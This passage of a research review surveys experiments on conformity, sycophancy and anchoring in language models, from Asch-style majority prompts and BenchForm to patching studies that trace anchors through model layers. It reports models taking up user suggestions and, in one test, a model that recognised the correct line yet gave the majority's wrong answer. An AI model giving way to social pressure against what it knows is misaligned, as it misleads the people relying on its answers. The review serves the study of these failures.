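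A low rate of giving in to users doesn't settle the matter either. Shapira and colleagues ran a further test in which the model had first got half the questions wrong, and the user then suggested the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 78 percent. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the correct suggestions. Ma and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained a model to resist pressure. Opus 5 may just have been more confident in its first answers, in which case its resistance is weak evidence of how it regards users.

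A more direct test would state the same accuracy for the user and an independent source, and make each one's suggestions correct at that rate. A model that only updated on the evidence would shift equally towards both. If the model followed the user more often, the difference would measure deference.

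## Agreement with a majority

When a prompt says that seven participants all chose B, both their number and their agreement could be reasons to reconsider. Most experiments on such prompts adapt Asch's conformity experiments. Almost every model tested follows a unanimous majority some of the time, but the rates range from zero to nearly 100 percent. Much of this variation depends on the majority's answer. The newest models switch easily between answers they already treat as acceptable, but almost never switch to a plainly unsuitable one.

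### Asch's experiment as a prompt

Asch's students heard the others call out their answers before giving their own. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts this setup to a text prompt. The prompt describes the model as a participant in an experiment, gives a question with its options, and lists each earlier participant's answer on its own line, such as "Participant 1: I choose B", before the model's turn. There are between one and nine of these invented participants, and they all give the same wrong answer. In one example, a model correctly names Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge when asked alone, but answers King's College after the invented participants have chosen it.

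Asch needed a task that people could hardly get wrong. Zhu and colleagues instead kept only the factual questions that each model had answered correctly alone. This ensures that the model started with the right answer, but it may have guessed it. If a model gets 40 percent of a set of four-option questions right, it may know 20 percent and guess the other 80, in which case half of its right answers are lucky guesses. It is sensible to give up a guess when several people disagree. This may partly explain why Llama 3 8B conformed more in the subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78 across 57 exam subjects).

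Zhu and colleagues tested small models from four families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. All of them conformed to some degree, both on exam questions, trivia, common-sense questions and a counting task, and on political and social questions that have no right answer. Instruction tuning reduced conformity in every family, although Mistral and Qwen2 had conformed little to begin with. Base models may conform more because they tend to continue a pattern in the text, so after six lines that choose B, they would naturally write a seventh that also chooses B.

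In a control condition, the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers, so that no majority formed. Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly fell, however many participants there were, so the dialogue format alone did little harm. The control does not separate the effect of agreement among participants from that of simply repeating an answer. Hu and Qu found that repeating an answer in six lines with no speaker changes most right answers, which suggests that repetition matters a great deal.

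The participants' phrasing also affected conformity. All four families conformed more when the participants wrote "I think it is Kings" than when they wrote only "Kings", although the longer version contains no more evidence. Confident phrasing increased conformity further. Hesitant phrasing should reduce it, since people who admit that they are guessing deserve less weight. It did so in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but it increased conformity in Mistral and Qwen2. Newer models may treat confidence differently. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that they treated a stated reason as evidence, but asserted confidence as grounds for doubt.

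### Majorities with a track record

People trust a group more if it has been right before. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built this into BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning and language questions. One task asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, and another asks which of two sentences is sarcastic. Eleven models first answered alone. They then answered after six invented agents under four protocols:

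- Correct Guidance: all six agents give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: all six give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the agents answer five earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the current one.
- Doubt: the agents answer five earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer to the current one.

The table gives the percentage of initially right answers that became wrong in the largest model of each series.

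| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Wrong Guidance is the closest to Asch's experiment. Four of the five models were more easily swayed by the same kind of wrong majority when it had a good record, as a sound judge would be.

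Weng and colleagues call all three columns conformity rates, but the last one, Doubt, measures how often a model moves away from the majority's answer. Under Doubt, the agents end by giving the right answer, so a model that goes wrong has abandoned both their answer and its own. If it had only ignored the unreliable agents, it would have kept the right answer it started with.

Moving away from the agents can be reasonable, because several of the tasks have only two options, where an agent that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. Suppose a judge starts with no idea how accurate the agents are and then sees them get five out of five questions wrong. The chance that their next answer is right is about one in seven. On a two-option question, the judge should reject the agents' answer unless its own confidence in that answer is above 86 percent. But the prompt does not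 mark the earlier answers as wrong, so a model would have to notice the errors itself.

BenchForm's best-known result on group size comes from Doubt, in which the majority was wrong earlier but is right now. The rate for Llama 3 70B fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent as the majority shrank from six agents to three. Each agent that left the majority also had the opposite record, with right answers earlier and a wrong one now. Weng and colleagues attribute the fall to weaker peer pressure, but it therefore shows that the model retreated less from a discredited group when that group was smaller. It is little evidence of how a smaller wrong majority would affect the model.

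Qwen2 72B was an exception, and its conformity rate rose from 30.0 to 39.9 percent when the majority fell from six to five. Weng and colleagues suggest that a single dissenter can increase conformity. They report this result under the Trust protocol, but 30.0 percent is the model's rate under the Doubt protocol in their main results, so it is unclear whether the dissenter gave the right or the wrong answer.

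Correct Guidance measures how often conformity corrects a model's mistakes. Llama 3 70B replaced 35.9 percent of its wrong answers with right ones under this protocol, and gave up 14.7 percent of its right answers under Wrong Guidance. For Qwen2 72B, the figures were 56.1 and 28.9 percent. Six of the seven Llama and Qwen2 models were easier to correct than to mislead, whereas Qu and colleagues concluded the reverse from a baseline of mixed peers. The models' confidence was probably lower for the answers they got wrong, which would make those answers easier to change. The much smaller Qwen2 7B nearly always followed the agents, whether they were right or wrong, with rates of 98.7 and 95.3 percent.

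Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain 514 of their changed answers. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260. These replies are poor evidence of what caused the changes, because a model asked why it chose an answer and what it thinks of the others' answers can agree that those answers influenced it whether or not they did.

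### Frontier models and near-synonyms

The models in these two studies are now old. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent ones: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. They wanted a task as natural for a language model as comparing lines is for people, and chose ten sentences, each with a missing word, in the style of an American college entrance test.

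Each model first filled each blank 100 times in its own words. Any word it wrote at least five times counted as one it already used. A different model then supplied words that the tested model had never written for that blank, at three distances in meaning from the tested model's most frequent word. "Near" words leave the sentence's meaning much the same, "medium" words keep part of it, and "far" words change it completely or reverse it.

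The next test used multiple-choice questions, each offering two of these words and two far words as fillers. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants. The participants always gave the word of the pair that the model had chosen less often when alone. The table shows the average conformity shift with ten participants, in percentage points, and the number of questions with a statistically significant increase for at least one group size.

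| Pair of words | Shift with ten participants | Questions with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite and another word the model already used | 49 | 31 of 36 |
| Favourite and unused near word | 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Favourite and unused medium word | 24 | 28 of 60 |
| Favourite and unused far word | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Unused near and unused medium word | 43 | 47 of 60 |

With a single participant, the model shifted 22 points toward another word it already used. The shift grew as the number of participants rose to five. Between five and ten participants, it changed by less than 3 points on average for every kind of pair that showed a shift.

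Answers to individual questions could shift much more than the averages. In a sentence about the view that motivates hikers to reach a summit, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone. It chose "spectacular" 9 percent of the time after one participant had done so, 99 percent after two, and 100 percent after five. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the majority on a sentence about a gallery with few visitors. It picked "deserted" 43 percent of the time when alone, but only 2 percent of the time after five participants had picked it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found only two significant decreases of this kind.

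With ten participants, the average shift toward another word the model already used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both averages cover eight questions. Gemini 4 Argon's average is much less certain because it covers only two, as the model usually filled the blanks with the same word.

There is no single right choice between near-synonyms such as "breathtaking" and "spectacular", since a view can be both. These shifts therefore show that a model's preference changed, not that it gave up something it knew. A writer who finds two words equally good loses nothing by using the one others prefer.

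The far words are a better counterpart to Asch's wrong lines, because most of them spoil the sentence. In one example, a free and widely advertised exhibition was nonetheless almost "full". In another, a bridge looked solid but its supports were badly "reinforced". Ten participants almost never led a frontier model to choose such a word over its favourite. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe the shift toward unused words as closer to normative influence. But the shift disappears once a word no longer fits, so it looks more like choosing between acceptable answers than giving in to a group.

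They also suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few participants. Their experiment does not test this, because each trial starts afresh and has only one step.

### Questions with a right answer

In September 2026, Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families nine tasks with definite answers, including science exams, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-judgement test. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly on its own. They then gave the model the same question in a new conversation, where seven participants all answered with the same wrong letter and gave no reasons.

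The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with about a third of the time for Asch's subjects. One very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, raised this average by conforming 40.8 percent of the time. No other model exceeded 16.9 percent, and the other eleven averaged about 10.8 percent. Across the whole study, 4.4 percent of replies were a wrong option that the majority had not chosen, so some answers changed for reasons other than agreement. This instability probably contributed a little to the 13.3 percent too.

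Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, 23 models switched to the majority's wrong answer even when one participant gave the right one. They did so 15.3 percent of the time on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), 46.0 percent on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 54.9 percent on SimpleQA (questions about obscure facts).

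These figures are compatible with the synonym results. The best models moved 49 points on average between words they already used, while much weaker models gave up right answers only 13.3 percent of the time. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but a conformity rate is evidently of little use for understanding a model without a description of the question and the alternative.

### More participants, dissenters and allies

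Most studies find that larger majorities have more influence. Zhu and colleagues found that conformity rose as they added participants, and the 23-model study found an increase at every step on all three of its question sets. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that conformity grew little beyond five participants, and GPT-6 Sol moved less with ten participants than with five on every kind of pair that showed a shift.

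A levelling-off is reasonable if the participants' mistakes overlap. Under the formula for correlated errors, *k* participants whose errors have correlation *ρ* never count as more than 1 ÷ *ρ* independent ones. With the correlation of 0.39 measured among nine LLM judges, five participants count as 1.95 independent ones and ten count as 2.22. A judge who assumed this much overlap would hardly react to the additional five. The formula does not explain why GPT-6 Sol moved less with ten participants than with five, though perhaps ten identical answers look contrived.

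In Asch's experiments, people made far fewer errors when one other participant gave the right answer. Models don't seem to respond this way. When Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong participants with an ally who gave the right answer, average conformity went from 13.3 to 14.1 percent, a difference well within chance. The four largest models conformed less, by 0.6 to 3.5 points, and five of the smaller ones conformed more.

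A single ally should have only a small effect on a judge who simply counts opinions, because six votes against one are nearly as decisive as seven against none. Asch's partner helped people far more than one extra vote could justify. In further results from Soffer and colleagues, the models' answers also seem to follow the number of opinions on each side. In the two smallest models, conformity was 25.2 percent with two allies, 15.2 percent with three and 3.5 percent with four, which gave the right answer the majority. In the largest models, conformity had already fallen to 1.3 percent with three allies.

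The 23-model study found a clearer benefit from one correct dissenter, which lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 on SimpleQA. The study attributes this to the content of the dissenter's answer, not to the break in unanimity. However, Zhu and colleagues found that a dissenter with a different wrong answer also reduced conformity, at least in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Soffer and colleagues cite two other experiments with conflicting results. In one, a few correct answers among the peers reduced conformity on visual tasks. In the other, a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions. One correct dissenter therefore cannot be relied on to protect a model from a wrong majority.

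All of these participants follow a script, whereas *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared live groups of models with groups of people on a card-selection task. The models' revisions followed the other members' current choices more closely than people's did, although both held on to their initial choices to some extent. Following the majority helped when it had the better answer, but a single move toward a worse majority answer could erase a group's gain over its individual members.

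### Own group and other group

People conform more to a group they belong to. Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment from 1990 in which public conformity was 32 percent at baseline, 58 percent when the majority belonged to the subject's own group, and 8 percent when it belonged to another group. They tested models for the same pattern by adding a sentence about group membership to the prompt and a label to each participant's answer.

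The study divided participants into groups in three ways. In the first, the model belonged to "Group Blue" and others to "Group Green", with no explanation of the labels. In the second, some participants were AI assistants like the model and others were human. In the third, some came from the model's own family, such as Llama, and others were GPT models. The table gives conformity averaged across the three ways of grouping. Without labels or an ally, conformity was 13.3 percent.

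| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from own group | Correct ally from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

The effects run in the same direction as in the human experiment but are smaller. Conformity rose by 3.4 points when the majority came from the model's own group and fell by 5.7 points when it came from the other group. The meaningless colours reduced conformity to the other group the most, to 4.2 percent. Human majorities were the exception, producing 11.8 percent conformity, which did not differ reliably from the unlabelled baseline. Training may lead models to give weight to human input, or models may treat unlabelled study participants as human by default, in which case labelling them as human changes nothing.

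Lower conformity looks like an improvement here only because every majority Soffer and colleagues tested was wrong. A group's colour is unrelated to its accuracy, so a model that discounts Group Green because of its label would presumably also discount it when it was right.

The strangest figure in the table is 21.4 percent, because a participant who gives the right answer but belongs to the other group makes the model more likely to follow its own group's wrong answer. One possible explanation is that a lone outsider makes the labels noticeable. The label doesn't distinguish anyone when all seven participants are "Group Blue", but when six Blues say C and one Green says B, the groups line up with the answers, and a slight preference for its own group would push the model towards C.

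Labels that claim trustworthiness have a similar effect. In another experiment, Soffer and colleagues described participants as safety-aligned or safety-audited, or as lacking that credential. When the prompt did not mention the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6 percent if the wrong majority had the credential and fell to 6.2 percent if it did not. When the model and the majority both had the credential, conformity was 23.5 percent, and adding a correct ally without the credential raised it to 35.8 percent. A safety audit is at best indirect evidence that someone can answer a science question, and the model cannot check whether the label is true.

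### Human experts

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether models are more likely to follow an answer when it is attributed to experts. They gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and moral judgement. A sentence added to the question said that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for each type of source.

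The next table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had given it.

| Questions | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 |
| General reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 |
| Moral judgement | 63.9 | 38.7 |

Friends had about the same influence as other language models. These percentages include questions that the tested models would have got wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, the tested models got 10 to 12 percent of questions wrong without any added sentence, so nine language models had only a small effect and nine experts had a substantial one.

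Bajaj and Tiganj describe this as a strong bias toward experts. They point out that the answers were uninformative on average, but the prompt did not reveal this, and experts are normally more reliable than friends. Their measurements on Llama 3.3 70B allow an estimate of how accurate each group would have to be to justify its influence on the model. When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the natural log of the odds of that answer rose by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Bayes' rule would justify that increase if the experts were independent and each was right 71 percent of the time. The corresponding accuracy is 60 percent for other language models and 56 percent for friends.

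It is modest to assume that experts are right 71 percent of the time, but more questionable to assume that nine of them judge independently, particularly when they are supposed to have read the same short passage.

In a second experiment, the models were shown opposite answers from one person and another language model. They changed their original answers in only about 4 to 13 percent of cases. When the person was an expert, 81 to 95 percent of these changes were toward the expert's answer, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, only 28 to 40 percent were toward the friend's answer, so models that changed their answers followed the other language model more often than the friend.

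A preference for human experts may not extend to other tasks. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms. When the same models had to bet on one after seeing how each had performed, they chose the algorithm more often. Even in the heart disease task, where they favoured the algorithm least, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time and the human 34.6 percent.

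### Votes that have no right answer

In all of these experiments, a model could be following others because they may know better. To look for normative influence, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a choice that is largely a matter of preference. They prompt the model as a participant in a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They tell it, for example, that it privately prefers the apple and that several colleagues have informally favoured the banana. The model then votes.

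The versions differ in one sentence, which says either that the ballot is secret or that everyone will see each person's name and vote. The colleagues' opinions are equally informative in both cases, so a model that treats them only as evidence should vote the same way. With four colleagues, four of the six models sided with them more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot, but it conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform in any version.

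Other additions to the prompt also increased conformity. Most models followed the colleagues more often if they would keep working with them afterwards. Five of the six also did so if the colleagues had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting, an example of informational influence. When the prompt described earlier meetings in which a large majority had voted for a certain speaker's choice, four models became more likely to follow that speaker's choice of fruit. Giving a different speaker the same shirt colour as the popular one made three models more likely to follow that different speaker and one less likely.

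The difference between secret and public ballots is the best evidence in this literature that something other than information can change a model's answer, but it has a simpler explanation than a wish for acceptance. The prompt assigns the model a role and a preference, so the model isn't giving up a belief of its own when it votes differently. Mentioning a public vote or a performance review may just indicate what a person in that role would probably do. The 120 repetitions per condition also used almost identical prompts, mostly at a temperature of zero or close to it, so they show little about how the models would vote on other matters.

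The result also contrasts with Shapira and colleagues' finding that a user's wrong belief had about the same effect whether or not the user would see the answer. They told the models that only factual correctness counted, whereas Bito and colleagues' task had no correct answer, so going along with others was hardly a mistake. An audience may affect a model's answer mainly when nothing else distinguishes the options.

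### Whether models recognise the experiment

Models may have learned how Asch's subjects are supposed to behave. In Bose's test, gpt-oss-120b followed the wrong majority only when the prompt named Asch's experiment. Some of its replies identified the correct line but then gave the majority's answer. One noted that the correct line was 15 units long and still followed the group's consensus. In those replies the model had not misjudged the lines, and it did not need the group's information.

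Bose tested whether the model was reproducing the textbook case by replacing the lines with strings of invented symbols that the model had to match. Conformity fell from 83.3 to 39.2 percent, with the experiment still named in the prompt. Familiar material therefore explains only some of the effect. The rest could come from a general idea of how conformity experiments turn out, or from the words "Asch conformity experiment" themselves, which a model could treat as an instruction to conform. Giving the test a wrong name would help separate these explanations, but Bose had not yet tried this.

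Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, hardly conformed in either version until the prompt also described it as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. When the prompt included both that description and the experiment's name, the model followed the majority in 46.2 percent of trials with lines but only 3.8 percent with symbols, as one would expect if it were recalling the famous task. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the Llama models sometimes made errors on the symbols even when they answered alone.

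Recognition of Asch's experiment is unlikely to explain why the frontier models shifted between synonyms. Their prompts listed other participants in the same way, but a model imitating Asch's subjects should also have chosen some of the words that spoiled the sentence, and the six models almost never did.

It is also unlikely to explain the high rates on Soffer and colleagues' version of the line task, where all five models with 8 billion parameters or fewer followed the majority more than 32 percent of the time. One of the five, Llama 3.1 8B, never conformed on Bose's line task when the prompt gave it no personality, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Soffer and colleagues drew the lines as rows of equals signs, which small models often misjudged even when they answered alone. It is reasonable for a model that cannot reliably tell which row is longer to use the others' answers.

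## Confidence and what happens inside the model

Models tend to shift their answers most on questions where their confidence is lowest. Temkit reported this for earlier verdicts, and it holds for stray numbers and majorities too. It is the most consistent finding about when models are swayed, although the arithmetic of probabilities may explain much of it. Researchers know much less about what happens inside a model between reading an anchor and giving an answer. They have traced the effect of stray numbers through a few small models, but have barely begun to do the same with majorities.

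### Confident answers move less

Owusu and Feldman tested whether a model's confidence or its accuracy better predicts how far an irrelevant number shifts its answer. They took 50 factual questions, each with a low and a high anchor, from a collection of anchoring experiments on people, and introduced the anchor with a sentence about a slot machine. They tested a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model from each of two families, Llama and Qwen. All six models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the distilled ones had been trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

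On the question of Gandhi's age at death (he was 78), the anchors are 64 and 79. The model's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any of the nine fixed answers in the control condition. Its error is the gap between its average answer and 78, divided by 78. The total variation distance between its answer probabilities with an anchor and those in the control condition measures how far its answers moved. Six models, 50 questions and two anchors give 600 of these distances.

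Owusu and Feldman then ran a regression to estimate how the distance depends on confidence and error together. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the distance was 0.037 smaller on average, or 0.052 smaller in a version that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Error made no significant difference once confidence was taken into account. The main findings held on a larger set of 99 questions.

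Confidently wrong models therefore resist anchors about as well as confidently right ones. A model that gives 90 percent to the answer 70 is wrong about Gandhi, but the slot machine will hardly change its answer. Another model might give only 40 percent to its top answer, 78, and move a good deal even though 78 is right. Resistance to an anchor is no sign that a model knows the answer. Developers can use the model's probabilities in the control condition to identify fragile answers, even if they don't know the right ones. A confidently wrong model may also be hard to correct with a true number, though Owusu and Feldman tested only irrelevant ones.

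A model can show this pattern without any special defence against anchors. Suppose that seeing 79 always triples the odds of 79 over 78. A model that was evenly split between the two will now give 79 a probability of 75 percent, a distance of 0.25. If the model started with 95 percent on 78, the probability of 79 rises only from 5 to 13.6 percent, a distance of 0.09. At 99 percent, the distance is 0.02. These distances would be the same if 78 were the wrong answer. Bayes' rule also multiplies odds, so a sound judge who received real evidence would show the same pattern, and the link with confidence doesn't show whether a movement is a bias or a sensible update. Here the movement is a mistake only because the slot machine has nothing to do with Gandhi.

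The link was stronger after further training. An extra standard deviation of confidence reduced the distance by 0.084 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.066 in the distilled ones, but by only 0.012 across the two base models, which was not significant. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base models do have the link but express confidence on scales that don't match. Their evidence is a regression for each model, with a separate baseline for every question. Unlike the pooled results, these regressions cannot separate the effect of confidence from the baseline, because each model has only one confidence value per question.

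High anchors moved the probabilities more than low ones, especially when the model was moderately confident. In the separate regressions, the difference was significant in four of the six models. This difference may partly reflect how far the anchors were from the right answer, which the regressions did not control for. In the Gandhi example, the high anchor is one year away and the low anchor is fourteen years away. A later multiple-choice experiment, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, also found larger total variation distances after high anchors in all four of its models. But the average answer of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, moved further after low anchors (6.3 percent of the range of options) than after high ones (2.3 percent).

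### Confidence against a majority

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when several participants all gave one wrong answer. They measured each model's confidence with no participants present. For multiple-choice exam questions, they used the log probability of the option the model chose. For open-ended trivia, they sampled several answers to each question and estimated how consistent they were. In every model, confidence was higher on questions where the model never conformed, however many participants there were, than on questions where it conformed at least once, and the difference was highly significant.

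This result is narrower than Owusu and Feldman's because Zhu and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly. It shows that the model abandons a correct answer more easily when it is less confident in it. It can't show whether the model would also resist a majority when it is confident but wrong.

Confidence protects some models better than others. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) put three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under pressure from either one authoritative user or three agents that agreed on a wrong answer. Before applying pressure, they measured confidence as the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one. InternLM3 8B almost never gave way when this margin was above 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B still gave way to the user about 20 percent of the time at a margin of 0.8. Under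 the more forceful version of group pressure, Qwen2.5 7B gave way more than 60 percent of the time even when the margin was close to 1.

Some of the frontier models' word choices were also exceptions. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, GPT-6 Sol had a 100 percent probability of choosing "breathtaking", yet it switched completely to "spectacular". A probability that high can mean either that a model rates the alternatives as unacceptable or that it habitually picks one of several good answers, and habits seem much easier to change.

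### Tracing an anchor through the layers

Researchers study how an anchor affects an answer by looking at the calculations inside open-weight models. A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to calculate the next token.

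Activation patching tests which of these internal values matter. It uses three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to selected words, such as "fjords" and "2,500", which disturbs the probabilities of the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved values for one word at one layer.

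If the probabilities return most of the way to those of the clean run, the restored values held information the answer depended on. Researchers repeat the third run for each word and layer to map where that information was.

Huang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They used six two-step questions and four questions with an irrelevant number, all of which had shown anchoring in their main experiment. They compared the runs using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the noise produces a divergence of 2 from the clean run and restoring a word reduces it to 0.5, that word gets a score of 1.5.

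In the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the answer, but only before the middle layers. They generally mattered no more than the words naming the subject of the second question, and often mattered less. The model's own first reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect. This suggests that in these six questions the anchoring came from the user's text rather than from the model trying to be consistent with its first reply. The irrelevant numbers also mattered mostly in the early layers.

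Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is still combining tokens into meaningful units. But the fading could also occur because attention has already copied the information about the anchor to later tokens by the middle layers. Restoring the anchor's original position would then do nothing, even if the anchor's influence were still fully present elsewhere. The map shows when that position stops mattering, which may be well before the anchor stops affecting the answer.

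The scores also reflect a word's overall effect on the answer, including effects unrelated to anchoring. Adding noise to "2,500" could change the answer by removing the pull toward 2,500 or by making the prompt harder to interpret. Ten questions tested on one model are also too few to support a claim about language models in general.

*Anchors in the Machine* takes a simpler approach that does not examine the model's internals. Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts, one of which was the anchor, and ran six small older models on all 16 combinations of parts. He then measured how much adding the anchor changed the log probability of each answer, and averaged the changes over all 101 answers from 0 to 100 percent. High anchors usually raised the models' estimates, but they did not always raise this average, and in GPT-Neo 125M it often fell. The mismatch is not surprising, because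 the average gives every answer equal weight. If an anchor raised the log probabilities of high answers and lowered those of low answers by the same amount, the estimate would shift but the average would stay the same.

### Connections that carry the number

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways* separates the anchor's effect from other changes more carefully. It turns 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine lettered options, which include the right answer and both anchors. For example, one question has a right answer of 27 days, a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. The control prompt keeps the sentence about the slot machine but replaces the number with a string of X's with the same number of tokens, so any difference in results between the prompts must come from the number itself.

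The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model calculates for possible tokens before converting them into probabilities:

logit difference = logit of the right answer − logit of the anchor's answer

This difference is the logarithm of the odds of the right answer over the anchor. If it falls when the anchor appears, the anchor has become more likely relative to the right answer. It fell on average in all four models, by amounts ranging from 0.12 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 7.10 in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. A fall of 0.12 reduces the odds by about 11 percent, and a fall of 7.10 divides them by about 1,200. In most cases, the measure agreed reasonably well with the shift in the model's average answer, but the agreement was weak for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after high anchors (a correlation of 0.18).

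The next step is to find a small part of the model that accounts for the fall. The study treats a model as a network of components, each an attention unit or a feed-forward block, joined by connections that carry one component's output to another. Patching the connections one by one would take too long, so the study estimates their importance from gradients, which show how much a small change at each point would alter the logit difference. It then runs the control prompt, keeps only the highest-ranked connections at their control values, and gives everything else the values from the anchored prompt. Suppose the logit difference is 2 in the control condition and −1 with the anchor. If the mixed run gives 1.7, the selected connections have recovered 2.7 of the 3 points, or 90 percent.

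The study repeated this with larger and larger selections and combined the results into a score, where 1 is the best possible. Selecting connections gave scores of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best method, while selecting whole components gave 0.60 to 0.71. Randomly selected connections scored 0.25 to 0.33. A component usually sends its output to many later ones, and only some of those routes may carry the anchor's influence. Selecting connections can pick out those routes, whereas selecting a component includes all of them. Connections also work better than components in studies of other tasks, so the difference isn't specific to anchoring. It is still evidence against the idea that a few "biased" components cause the effect and could be switched off.

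Low and high anchors appear to act through largely the same pathway within a model. About two thirds of the top-ranked 5 percent of connections were the same for both, and the connections found with one anchor also recovered the other's effect well. But the rankings of connections are imprecise. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the top 5 percent for low anchors recovered only 41 percent of the low-anchor effect, while the top 5 percent for high anchors recovered 81 percent of it.

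The pathway is less stable across versions of a model. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model also shared about two thirds of their top connections, but the top connections from one version did not always recover the effect in the other. For low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B recovered 92 percent of the effect, compared with 29 percent when the connections were selected from the instruction-tuned version. The exchange worked much better for high anchors. A remedy that blocks particular connections would therefore need retesting after each round of training.

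The important connections were also concentrated in different layers, the earlier ones in Llama and the middle and later ones in Qwen. The early-layer result from Huang and colleagues fits the other Llama results, but it evidently does not hold for anchoring in general.

All of these results depend on the multiple-choice format. The same sentence about a slot machine can push a model toward its number or away from it, depending on how many options there are. With nine options, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct moved toward both anchors on 66 percent of the questions. With two options, it did so on only 2 percent, and on average it moved away from whichever anchor it had seen. The study also used only irrelevant numbers, so it is unknown whether the model processes useful numbers through the same connections. If it does, blocking those connections would also make the model ignore useful information.

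### Whether reading in order makes anchoring unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that no model of the usual type can be free of anchoring. Their argument starts from causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When an anchor comes before a question, the model can draw on the anchor as it processes the question. Attention weights are never negative, and they assume that at least some are above zero. They infer that something from the anchor always enters the question's hidden state, and that the estimate must therefore carry some information about the anchor.

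The last step does not follow, because later layers can discard or cancel what attention brings in. A model that answered 42 to every question could satisfy both of the theorem's assumptions, yet its answers would not depend on the anchor. A real model would probably retain some trace of the anchor, but the trace could be as small as a change in the tenth decimal place of a probability.

The theorem also proves less than its name suggests. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as an estimate that rises when the anchor rises, but the theorem concerns only whether the estimate depends on the anchor at all. It would hold equally well for a model that always moved away from the anchor, or for one that used reliable numbers sensibly.

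Wu and colleagues estimate that the effect is at least 3.2 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit), which is impossible in their own experiment. They get this figure by multiplying 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats of information. But each question has only two anchors, a low one and a high one, so an answer that revealed exactly which one the model had seen would carry at most the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69 nats. They call the 3.2 a rough estimate, but it is more than four times this maximum.

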